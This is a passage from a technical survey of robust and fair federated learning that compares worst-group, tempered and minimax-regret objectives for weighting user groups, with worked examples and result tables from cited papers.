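Here $\hat F(\theta)$ is the list of all the domains' losses, and $\mathrm{Proj}_W$ replaces a weight vector with the nearest one in the admissible set. If the developer caps South's weight at 60% and an update raises it to 65%, the projection moves it back to 60%. The final model uses the average of the parameters from all steps. For convex losses, the gap between its worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

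They tested the full simplex on three ordinary datasets, which they divided into domains. For text, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better.

| Task | Domain | Pooled training | Agnostic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income, % accuracy | Doctorate | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| | No doctorate | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| Recognising clothes, % accuracy | Shirt | 71.2 | 74.5 |
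| | Pullover | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| | T-shirt or top | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Predicting text, perplexity | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| | Conversation | 62.5 | 78.5 |

Performance on the worst domain improved in every experiment. On the clothing data, average accuracy also rose, from 81.8% to 82.3%. On the income data, the group with only 413 training examples gained about two points and everyone else lost about two, so overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. On text, a model trained only on documents had a perplexity of 84.0 on documents and 616 on conversation. Agnostic training came close to that document perplexity while avoiding such a high perplexity on conversation. No experiment used a smaller admissible set, though the theory suggests that one would have reduced these drops in performance.

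### The cost of communication

Sending a model to phones and back takes far longer than computing on them. Ro and colleagues estimate that a direct implementation of the algorithm would take at least a few hundred thousand rounds of communication. In their version, AgnosticFedAvg, each phone trains on its own data for several steps per round, using domain weights that the server sends with the model. The phone then returns its new parameters, along with its loss and number of examples in each domain.

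With $c$ phones per round, $p$ domains and $P$ model parameters, FedAvg transmits $2cP$ numbers per round and AgnosticFedAvg transmits $2cP + 4cp$. For 500 phones, three domains and a model with a million parameters, AgnosticFedAvg adds 6,000 numbers to FedAvg's one billion. The server needs only totals across phones, so encryption can hide which domain each phone belongs to.

Ro and colleagues tried this on a Spanish keyboard with 1.5 million phones and about 141 million sentences, over 3,000 rounds. The perplexities were:

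| Training | Argentina | Other Latin American countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| Argentina only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| AgnosticFedAvg | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

Training on this objective lowered perplexity for Argentina, which had the highest perplexity under pooled training, but the highest perplexity of any region rose from 56.0 to 60.6. Ro and colleagues present Argentina's improvement as a success, though the pooled model was better by the objective's standard. The training seems to have kept favouring Argentina after another region had become the worst off.

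Their simulations gave better results. On posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, the highest perplexity fell slightly, from 53.1 (for answers) to 52.7 (for questions), but perplexity for questions had risen from 43.4 to reach that level. In handwriting recognition with two sources, accuracy on the worse source rose from 82.6% to 84.9%.

When clients take many steps between messages, each client's model drifts towards what suits its own data. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, show that the average of these models can then converge to the wrong point if the step size stays constant, even when every client computes exact gradients. They correct for this by adding to each client's gradient the difference between the overall gradient and the client's own at the start of the round. The error then shrinks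 by a constant factor per round. Their proof requires an objective that curves in the adversary's variables as well as the model's, so it doesn't cover the agnostic objective, which is linear in the adversary's variables (the weights).

### Uncertainty inside each client

Even if the developer knew the mix, a client with 25 examples would give only a rough idea of its own population. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, guard against this uncertainty too, as Konti and colleagues did for data held in one place. For each client, they consider the set of distributions reachable by moving its data points a limited distance. The robust objective uses the worst of these distributions for each client and the worst mix across clients. It splits into a separate problem for each client, so the data can stay with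 the clients.

If the sets contain the clients' true distributions, the true loss does not exceed the robust objective's value and is at most $L(2r+\delta)$ below it. Here $L$ is how steeply the loss can change with the data, $r$ is the radius of the largest set, and $\delta$ is now the greatest distance between two clients' distributions. More data allows a smaller $r$ but does not change $\delta$. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper, concludes that once $\delta$ dominates, a developer should make the clients more alike or narrow the set of weights instead of collecting more data.

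The algorithm contacts only some clients per round and lets them take several local steps. In the simulation, clients took three local steps per round, so 6,561 training steps needed only 2,187 rounds. This approach slows the guaranteed convergence rate from $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-3/8}$.

The simulation predicts demand in six markets. An emerging market supplies 60% of the training data and a volatile late-stage market supplies 2.5%, but these shares are reversed when the model is used. With every client taking part, the mean squared error was 0.0352 for FedAvg, 0.0148 for agnostic federated learning and 0.0136 for the new method. Hedging over the mix accounts for nearly all the improvement, and the new method's further gain over agnostic federated learning is smaller than the variation between runs. FedAvg had the lowest error when the mix did not change, and the new method had the lowest only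 once the mix had shifted about halfway to the full reversal.

Other recent work changes the problem by training separate models or adding constraints. Tharakan and Fischione (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints*, give each client its own model and penalise differences between neighbouring clients' models. They add the worst weighted loss over an admissible set of weights to the total loss. There is no server, and clients send compressed updates to their neighbours only when their model has changed enough. Where separate models are feasible, improving results for one group need not harm another as much, so the choice of weights matters less. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) keeps one model but adds constraints, because good performance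 for the worst-off client does not by itself prevent safety violations.

### Where an admissible set could come from

A developer could start from a census. Suppose South has 40% of the population, and its people are between half as likely and twice as likely as North's to use the system. South's share of users is then between 25% and 57%, and the rule picks B in the four-model example. Nearly all of this range comes from the assumption about uptake, since the census figure may be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

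Once people are using the system, a random sample of their sessions is better evidence. If half of 400 sampled sessions come from South, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 55%, and the rule still selects B, but narrowly. With 1,600 sessions, the upper end falls to about 52.5% and the rule selects A. Doing the same calculation on the training data would be a mistake, because the main problem with that data is bias in who takes part. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can be very narrow and still exclude the true share.

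Before a launch, a developer who forecasts three scenarios for next year's users can list one mix for each. Minimizing the largest loss among the three mixes also covers every blend of them. If some mixes are more likely than others, Mohri and colleagues suggest adding the logarithm of each mix's prior probability to its loss before taking the maximum, so that an unlikely mix needs a much higher loss to determine the result.

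Rahimi and Kalogerias hedge against an unknown mix of clients when the server cannot tell which ones take part. They have clients concentrate on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of their losses, which amounts to letting any part of the mix count for up to $1/\alpha$ times its share. In the strictest version, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 makes the bound on the training error ten times as large, so the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many rounds.

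None of this helps people who never take part, because scaling a group's weight has no effect when that weight is zero. The full simplex doesn't include them either, because it contains only mixes of the clients who supplied data. Mohri and colleagues' bound can be extended to such cases, but it then grows with the distance between the real users' data and the nearest admissible mix.

### Uncertain facts and disputed weights

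The same mathematics applies when people disagree about whose losses matter more. Mohri and colleagues apply it to protected classes such as men and women, which amounts to minimax fairness. They point out that it corrects only bias that comes from the training procedure. If recorded salaries reflect discrimination against women, a model that predicts them accurately for both sexes will reproduce that discrimination.

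Rahimi and Kalogerias separate how often clients are available from how important the designer wants them to be. Both can be uncertain. Suppose that South has between 30% and 50% of users, and that people disagree about whether a user in South should count the same as one in North or up to one and a half times as much. South's weight is then between 30% and 60%, and the rule picks B. If a perfect count puts South at 40% of users, only the moral disagreement remains, so the range shrinks to between 40% and 50% and the rule picks A.

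The guarantee also means something different in each case. When the uncertainty is about users, one mix will be the real one, and the worst-case value is an upper limit on the average loss under it. The developer can measure that mix after launch and retrain. In a moral dispute, no later measurement reveals the right weights. The worst-case value is then an upper limit on how badly any party would rate the model by its own weights, provided those weights are in the set. Excluding a weighting therefore needs a different kind of justification in a moral dispute, because it denies the weighting's supporters that assurance, while excluding a mix of users only predicts that the mix won't occur.

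## Objectives between the average and the worst group

A developer may find it too cautious to guard against every weighting in the full simplex, but have no evidence for ruling out particular ones. One option is a tempered objective, which lies between the average loss and the worst-group loss, with a single parameter setting how close it is to either. There are several families of these objectives, which differ in how they treat a group that is only slightly worse off than the rest and in whether the units of the loss matter.

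### A blend of the average and the maximum

Let $r$ be a vector of reference weights, such as equal weights or the groups' shares of users. The simplest tempered objective puts a share $\alpha$ on the worst-group loss and the rest on the weighted average:

$$B_\alpha(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\sum_a r_a F_a(\theta) + \alpha \max_a F_a(\theta)$$

The blend equals the average when $\alpha = 0$ and the maximum when $\alpha = 1$. In the four-model example with equal reference weights, it is $0.35 + 0.25\alpha$ for A, $0.36 + 0.14\alpha$ for B, $0.39 + 0.01\alpha$ for C and $0.415 + 0.055\alpha$ for D. It is lowest for A up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.09, for B from there to about 0.23, and for C above that. At $\alpha = 0.2$, B has the lowest value at 0.388, just below C's 0.392.

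Minimising the blend is the same as minimising the worst weighted loss over a shrunken simplex. To see this, take every weight vector $w$ in the full simplex and move it most of the way towards $r$, giving $v = (1-\alpha)r + \alpha w$. Call the set of these vectors $W_\alpha$. Then

$$\max_{v \in W_\alpha} \sum_a v_a F_a = (1-\alpha)\sum_a r_a F_a + \alpha \max_{w \in \Delta} \sum_a w_a F_a = B_\alpha$$

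The first equality holds because the reference part does not depend on $w$, and the second because the largest weighted loss over the full simplex is the worst-group loss. The set $W_\alpha$ contains exactly the weight vectors that give each group $a$ a weight of at least $(1-\alpha)r_a$. Any weight vector $v$ that meets these minimums comes from $w_a = (v_a - (1-\alpha)r_a)/\alpha$, which is never negative and sums to one.

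With two equally weighted groups and $\alpha = 0.2$, each group's minimum weight is 0.4, so each weight can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst weighting gives South 0.6, and B's value is $0.4 \times 0.22 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.388$, as before. An intersection ranking could use the same range of weights, but it would leave some pairs of models unranked.

The same $\alpha$ has a stronger effect when there are more groups. With ten equally weighted groups and $\alpha = 0.2$, each group's weight can range from 0.08 to 0.28. The worst-off group then counts 3.5 times as much as any other, compared with 1.5 times when there are two groups.

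If $\alpha$ is below 1, every group with a positive reference weight keeps some weight, so the blend never picks model E, with losses of 0.40 and 0.40, over C. It can also pick models that no fixed weighting would. Of the three earlier models with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), it picks the third once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2.

### The mean of the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages the losses of the worst-off fraction $\beta$ of people and ignores the rest. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) give an equivalent form for single training examples, in which an adversary picks the weights but faces a cap on each one. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) has the version for groups:

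$$\max_{w \in \Delta} \sum_a w_a F_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_a \le \frac{r_a}{\beta}$$

The adversary raises the worst group's weight to its cap, then the next worst group's, until the weights sum to one. When $\beta = 1$, the caps equal the reference weights, which gives the average. When $\beta$ is at most the worst group's reference weight, that group can take all the weight, which gives the maximum. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) reverses this scale, with 0 for the average and 1 for the maximum.

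With two equally weighted groups, capping one weight at 0.6 also keeps the other at 0.4 or more, so $\beta = 5/6$ gives the same objective as the blend with $\alpha = 0.2$. The two differ when there are more groups. Suppose four equal groups have losses of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. With $\beta = 0.5$, the objective is 0.45, the mean of the two highest losses. If a model change raised the first group's loss to 0.25, this objective would stay at 0.45, whereas any blend with $\alpha$ below 1 would rise. A developer can make the objective reflect such increases by mixing the average with conditional value at risk. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) includes this combination among its examples.

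The version for single examples needs no group labels. If $\beta$ is 0.05, no group that makes up at least 5% of the data can have an average loss above the objective. But mislabelled examples can take up much of the weight, as they can with groups inferred from a model's errors.

### Power means

A power mean raises each loss to a power before averaging, so that high losses count for more:

$$M_p(\theta) = \Big(\sum_a r_a F_a(\theta)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

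The power mean is the average at $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives power means with $p \ge 1$ from standard axioms of welfare economics, applied to harm instead of benefit, and calls the result malfare. Except at the average and the maximum, minimising malfare is not equivalent to maximising a power mean of accuracy. If the losses in the four-model example are error rates, maximising the product of the two groups' accuracies selects B, while minimising malfare with $p = 3$ selects C. Losses with no upper limit, such as those used to train language models, generally have no matching non-negative benefit to maximise.

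Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, introduced this objective to federated learning, adapting it from methods for sharing capacity in wireless networks. Their q-fair federated learning minimises

$$\sum_a \frac{r_a}{q+1} F_a(\theta)^{q+1}$$

which selects the same models as a power mean with $p = q + 1$. In each training step, a group's gradient has weight $r_a F_a^q$. With $q = 1$, a phone with twice the loss of another therefore counts twice as much, whereas the blend gives the worst-off group the same extra weight however small the gap is.

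### Tilted losses and a penalised adversary

Tilted empirical risk minimization uses an exponential instead of a power. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it for single examples and for groups. For groups it is

$$R_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{t} \log \sum_a r_a e^{tF_a(\theta)}$$

The objective approaches the average as $t$ approaches zero and the maximum as $t$ grows. For small $t$, it is roughly the average plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses across groups. Each group's weight in the gradient is proportional to $r_a e^{tF_a}$. At $t = 1$, South's weight would be 0.62 under A, where the groups' losses differ by 0.50, and 0.505 under C, where they differ by 0.02.

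The same objective comes from group DRO if the adversary pays a penalty for moving its weights away from the reference. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(w \| r) = \sum_a w_a \log(w_a/r_a)$, which is zero only when $w = r$. Let $Z = \sum_a r_a e^{F_a/\lambda}$ and $w^*_a = r_a e^{F_a/\lambda}/Z$. Substituting these gives

$$\sum_a w_a F_a - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(w \| r) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(w \| w^*)$$

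The last term is zero when $w = w^*$ and lowers the value for any other $w$, so the adversary's best result is $\lambda \log Z$. This is the tilted loss with $t = 1/\lambda$. It approaches the average as the penalty $\lambda$ grows and the maximum as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, use the penalty to keep all the weight from going to one group. They update the weights gradually instead of setting them directly to $w^*$, because a high loss early in training may only mean that the network has not yet learned much. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use a quadratic penalty, $\frac{\eta}{2}\|w - r\|^2$, with equal reference weights. As long as no weight reaches zero, the resulting objective is the average loss plus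 a multiple of the variance in loss across groups.

In the four-model example, every family moves from A to B to C as its parameter changes:

| Objective | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, $\alpha$ | below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.23 | above 0.23 |
| Worst fraction, $\beta$ | above 0.92 | 0.81 to 0.92 | below 0.81 |
| q-fair, $q$ | below 0.15 | 0.15 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| Tilted, $t$ | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 3.2 | above 3.2 |
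| Quadratic penalty, $\eta$ | above 4.3 | 0.65 to 4.3 | below 0.65 |

Changing the units of the losses changes the figures for tilting and the quadratic penalty, but not those for the blend, the worst fraction and q-fair training. If the developer recorded the losses as percentages, so that 0.60 became 60, tilting with $t = 1$ would act like $t = 100$ and pick C instead of B. The q-fair figures do change if the developer adds a constant to every loss. With $q = 0.5$, q-fair training picks B, but adding 1 to every loss makes it pick A. This matters for language models because part of their loss comes from text that nobody could predict.

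### Early experiments

Li and colleagues tested q-fair training, and later tilting, on data spread over many devices or split into classes of unequal size. The table shows percentage accuracy on new data before and after tempering. The worst-off are the tenth of devices with the lowest accuracy, except in the HIV-1 rows, where they are the rarer of two classes in a biomedical dataset.

| Data and objective | Worst-off | Average |
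|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, $q = 1$ | 18.8 → 31.1 | 80.8 → 79.0 |
| Vehicle sensors, $q = 5$ | 43.0 → 69.9 | 87.3 → 87.7 |
| Tweets, $q = 1$ | 15.9 → 23.0 | 65.1 → 66.5 |
| Shakespeare, $q = 0.001$ | 39.7 → 42.1 | 51.1 → 52.1 |
| Vehicle sensors, $t = 0.1$ | 42.1 → 70.7 | 85.3 → 85.3 |
| HIV-1, $t = 0.1$ | 82.2 → 84.0 | 93.4 → 93.7 |
| HIV-1, $t = 50$ | 82.2 → 91.7 | 93.4 → 92.4 |

Most of these gains did not lower average performance, partly because of how the researchers chose the parameter. In the federated tilting experiments, Li and colleagues tried eight values of $t$ and kept the one with the fairest results that did not lower average performance. The table therefore shows that fairness could be improved on these datasets without lowering the average, but gives little evidence of how much the average would fall if fairness were pushed further. On HIV-1, much of the gain was also available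 without tempering. Ordinary training with a shifted decision threshold reached 91.6% on the rare class and 91.7% overall.

A tempered objective sometimes gave the worst-off group higher accuracy than the worst-case objective did. On the census income data that Mohri and colleagues used, Li and colleagues measured 73.0% accuracy for people with a doctorate under agnostic federated learning and 74.1% with a moderate $q$, with almost the same average accuracy. On the clothing data, accuracy for shirts rose from 71.4% under agnostic federated learning to 74.2% with a moderate $q$. They suspect that the sharp corners of the worst-case objective slow its training. If so, tempering would be useful even to a developer who cares only about the worst-off group.

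Tilting also allows a negative $t$, which lowers the weight of high losses. In a simulation with 100 annotators, 80 of whom labelled images at random, $t = -2$ gave the same accuracy as training only on labels from the 20 reliable annotators. A negative $t$ is useful when high losses come from noise, but it would also exclude people whose sincere preferences are unusual. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen positive $t$ can magnify biased or corrupted data.

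Positive and negative tilts can work together if the noise is within groups. On a version of HIV-1 with one rare example for every 20 common ones and 30% of the labels reshuffled, a positive tilt across classes and a negative tilt within them raised accuracy on the rare class from 24.0% to 77.8% and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 90.0%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the average and worst-group objectives with objectives in between. The groups are four random codebooks, each turning the same recordings into a different prediction task. Without a penalty, one codebook received all the weight at the reported step, although its loss was 3.35 and the lowest was 3.29. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the weights ranged only from 0.23 to 0.28.

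After training, the average word error rate over five languages was 8.9% with equal weights, 9.1% with no penalty and 8.4% with $\lambda = 1$. Portuguese, which had the least data and the most errors, had an error rate of 18.9% with equal weights and 17.7% with $\lambda = 1$. Since the groups were not languages or speakers, these results are evidence that tempering can improve training, but not that it strikes a good balance between people.

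Shen and colleagues report a clearer trade-off. In their tests, the minority group's test examples differ from its training examples. In CelebA, for instance, the blond men wear glasses only in the test photographs. The table compares ordinary group DRO with a version that learns the strength of the quadratic penalty from held-out data.

| Data | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 71.3 → 73.9 | 72.7 → 74.8 |
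| CelebA | 59.2 → 77.0 | 92.7 → 90.1 |
| Online comments | 34.8 → 57.9 | 87.8 → 79.1 |

On CelebA, the worst group gained 17.8 points and the average fell by 2.6. On the comments, the worst group gained 23.1 points and the average fell by 8.7. For comparison, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues train a second time with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. Across four datasets, their method raised the worst group's score by a mean of 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered the average score by 4.2.

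The learned penalty probably explains only a small part of Shen and colleagues' gains, because their method also fits most of the network to the held-out data. In a separate test with few group labels, they compared a learned penalty with a fixed one. With the learned penalty, worst-group accuracy was 0.7, 3.4 and 0.2 points higher on the three datasets, and average accuracy was 0.6, 0.3 and 1.1 points lower. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

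Tempering does not prevent overfitting either. *STaR-DRO* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter language model with another form of gradual reweighting, and finds that giving hard groups more weight can still lead the model to memorize their examples. Strong regularization helped, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues.

### Choosing the parameter

Developers usually train with several values and compare the results on held-out data. The criterion they use for the comparison can determine in advance how much the average counts relative to the worst group. Shen and colleagues choose the penalty that gives the lowest worst-group loss on held-out data. In their theory, a heavier penalty moves training away from the worst-group objective but makes the result depend less on which examples happened to be in a small group. Their penalty is thus a way to reach that objective with limited data. A developer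 who wants to give the average some importance for its own sake needs a different criterion, which held-out data cannot provide.

That developer may find it helpful to think of the parameter as setting an exchange rate. With two equally weighted groups, a move raises the blend if the better-off group loses less than $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ for each unit that the worse-off group gains. In the move from A to B, North loses 0.12 and South gains 0.10, which is a rate of 1.2. In the move from B to C, North loses 0.16 for the same gain, which is a rate of 1.6. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the limit is 1.5, so the first move raises the blend and the second lowers it. People who know nothing about training can discuss whether 1.5 is too high or too low.

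The worst fraction also has a plain meaning, since $\beta$ is the size of the smallest group the developer promises to protect. $q$ is harder to interpret. The values Li and colleagues settled on ranged from 0.001 to 5 depending on the dataset, so a value people agreed on for one system would mean little for another. They suggest training models with several values of $q$ and letting each device keep the model that works best for it, which avoids choosing a single $q$ where separate models are practical.

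### Learning the parameter from past decisions

If a respected decision maker has already traded some people's interests against others', we may be able to infer the parameter from those choices. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies this for power means of utilities, where higher is better. In its example, one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. A decision maker who maximises the total prefers the first, and one who maximises the minimum prefers the second, so the choice gives information about the exponent.

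The learner receives pairs of options, everyone's utility under each option, and the decision maker's choice from each pair. It then searches for the power mean that best reproduces those choices. The number of comparisons needed grows like $\log d$ if the weights of the $d$ people are known, and like $d \log d$ if the weights must also be learned. When each recorded choice is wrong with probability $\rho$, both numbers are multiplied by $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and 25 for 40%. Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated data and on the utilities of 18 stakeholders in a food charity, including donors, volunteers and the organisations that receive the food.

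These numbers are encouraging, but some choices cannot show which objective an official uses. Suppose an official prefers B to both A and C. If the official uses a blend with equal reference weights, $\alpha$ is between 0.09 and 0.23. But someone who always gives South a weight of 0.6, whether or not it is worse off, would make the same choices. We could distinguish the two only with a case in which North is worse off, so more comparisons among these four models would not help.

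The method also assumes that everyone's utilities are known and comparable between people. Its guarantee covers only how well it predicts the decision maker. A power mean learned from officials who neglected a group would reproduce the neglect, so people who dispute the officials' priorities have no reason to accept it.

### Does one parameter settle the dispute?

One objection to tempering is that it replaces a dispute about weights with a dispute about $\alpha$. This is true in the four-model example, because South is always worse off and choosing $\alpha$ is therefore the same as choosing South's weight. Someone who wants C will argue for an $\alpha$ above 0.23.

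Tempering helps when there are many groups. With ten groups, people would have to agree on nine independent weights, whereas tempering requires them to agree only on $\alpha$. Because $\alpha$ also isn't tied to any particular group, people can discuss how much priority the worst-off should have before they know who the worst-off will be. This seems to be an advantage over bargaining about each group's weight.

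The blend depends on prior agreement about the reference weights $r$, though. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, it picks A if South's reference weight is 0.4, B if it is 0.5 and C if it is 0.6. A dispute about whether to count people or language communities equally can therefore recur as a dispute about $r$. The choice also depends on how people are divided into groups. If the developer again splits North into east and west, giving each half of North's reference weight, the blend with $\alpha = 0.3$ switches from C to B, because C serves the west badly.

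A developer can't avoid choosing $\alpha$ by hedging over a range of values. The worst-group loss is never below the average, so every model's blended loss rises or stays the same as $\alpha$ increases, and its worst value is always at the top of the range. If some people want an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and others want 0.5, minimizing the worst blended loss over both gives the same model as using 0.5. The same holds for tilted losses and power means, which also never fall as their parameters increase.

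## Worst-case loss or worst-case regret

Worst-group training and tempered objectives give a group more weight when its loss is high, whether the model is serving the group badly or nobody could predict the group's outcomes well. In the second case, extra weight may help the group little and still make the model worse for everyone else.

### Noise that no model can remove

Suppose a model predicts patients' blood pressure next month and the loss is the squared error. Let $h(X)$ be the prediction for a patient with medical record $X$, $Y$ the pressure a doctor later measures, and $h_0(X)$ the average of $Y$ among patients with that record. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, split a group's expected loss into two parts:

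$$\mathbb{E}[(h(X)-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h(X)-h_0(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first part is how far the model's prediction is from the best possible one. The second is how much patients with identical records differ, which no model that uses only the record can reduce. Within one group the second part is constant, so minimising the loss also minimises the first part. The second part can vary widely between groups, so the group with the highest loss may simply be the one with the most noise.

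In linear regression, one noisy group alone can determine which model worst-group training picks. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* that worst-group training returns a group's own best model if that group still has the highest loss under it. For example, if two groups have best slopes of 0 and 2, noise variances of 1 and 5, and inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, a slope of $\theta$ gives them losses of $\theta^2+1$ and $(\theta-2)^2+5$. Worst-group training picks a slope of 2, where both losses are 5. A slope of 1 would give losses of 2 and 6, so compared with that slope, worst-group training raises the first group's loss by 3 to lower the second's by 1.

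### Subtracting what each group could attain

A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model could give it:

$$R_a(\theta) = F_a(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} F_a(\theta')$$

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose choosing the model whose largest regret is lowest. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, call the same objective minimax excess risk, because "regret" has another meaning in online learning theory. Mo and colleagues trace the criterion back to statistical decision theory, including work by Leonard Savage in 1951. For the two groups with best slopes of 0 and 2, minimizing the largest regret gives a slope of 1, which is equally far from both.

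Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two distributions and two candidates, 0.3 and 0.6, for a single estimate of both means. The first distribution always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and even a perfect estimate has a squared error of 0.25.

| Estimate | Loss on the first | Loss on the second | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
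| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing worst-case loss gives 0.6, because the noisy distribution has the higher loss under both estimates and 0.6 is slightly better for it. Minimizing worst-case regret gives 0.3, because 0.3 is 0.21 better for the first distribution and only 0.03 worse for the noisy one.

If the weights are fixed, subtracting each group's lowest loss doesn't change which model is best, because it lowers every model's weighted loss by the same amount. It matters only when an adversary picks the weights. Adding a constant to all of one group's losses doesn't change regret, so worst-case regret requires the groups' losses to have a common unit but not a common zero point, whereas worst-case loss requires both. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) extends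 worst-case regret to unequal noise across transformations of the data, such as rotated images.

In the four-model example, the lowest losses are 0.10 for North and 0.40 for South.

| Model | Regret for North | Regret for South | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Model B has the lowest worst-case regret, while model C has the lowest worst-case loss. South has the higher loss under every model, but North has the higher regret under all except A.

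### A case where worst-case loss chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that goes against their own method. It has three models and two groups, and one of the losses is slightly above 0.50, here taken as 0.51.

| Model | Loss for group 1 | Loss for group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

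Minimizing worst-case regret gives the second model, while minimizing worst-case loss gives the third. Agarwal and Zhang consider the third arguably the right choice. That seems right, because choosing the second instead lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 and raises group 2's by 0.50.

The first model causes this, even though both criteria rank it last. Its loss for group 1 is 0, so the other two models look almost equally bad for that group. Without it, the lowest loss for group 1 would be 0.50, the third model's worst regret would be 0.01, and regret would pick the third model too. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the best models for different groups differ greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

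### Dependence on the menu

This can happen whenever the available models change. Suppose the developer in the four-model example has only A and B. South's lowest attainable loss is then 0.50, so A's worst regret is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, and the developer picks A. If C becomes available, South's lowest attainable loss falls to 0.40, which raises A's worst regret to 0.20 and leaves B's at 0.12. The developer then switches to B, even though neither A nor B has changed and the developer doesn't use C.

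Worst-case loss and weighted averages give each model a score that doesn't depend on the other models, so adding a new model can change the choice only if the new model scores best.

One defence is that C shows South's loss could be lower. Before C was available, the lowest possible loss for South was 0.50, and A's was 0.10 higher. With C, the lowest is 0.40 and the difference is 0.20, which is a stronger reason to object to A. This defence seems reasonable if the developer could really release C, but it is much less convincing if C exists only to set a standard. For example, someone who prefers A could train a model with losses of 0 for North and 0.90 for South. Nobody would release it, but it would raise B's worst regret to 0.22 and leave A's at 0.20, so the choice would return to A.

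To prevent this, the developer could decide in advance which models count as available. For neural networks, this means fixing the architecture, data and amount of computation. A larger network may lower the best attainable loss much more for one group than for another, which alone can change which of two existing models has the lower worst regret. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) similarly notes that a bound on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another. A developer who changes the architecture would have to calculate the regrets again.

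### Regret when some weights are ruled out

For a smaller admissible set $W$, Agarwal and Zhang compare each model's weighted loss with the lowest weighted loss under the same weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in W} \Big[\sum_a w_a F_a(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a F_a(\theta')\Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the cost of not having known the weights in advance. For each model it is the largest of several linear functions of $w$, one for each rival model, so its highest value is at a corner of the set. Suppose each group's weight in the four-model example is between 0.4 and 0.6. It is then enough to check the two ends of the range:

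| Model | Regret if South's weight is 0.4 | Regret if South's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.032 | 0 |
| C | 0.088 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.104 | 0.038 |

A has the lower worst-case regret, at 0.012 against 0.032 for B. But B has the lower worst-case loss over the same range, because worst-case loss depends only on the end where South counts for more. At that end B is slightly better than A, but at the other end it is worse by more than twice as much.

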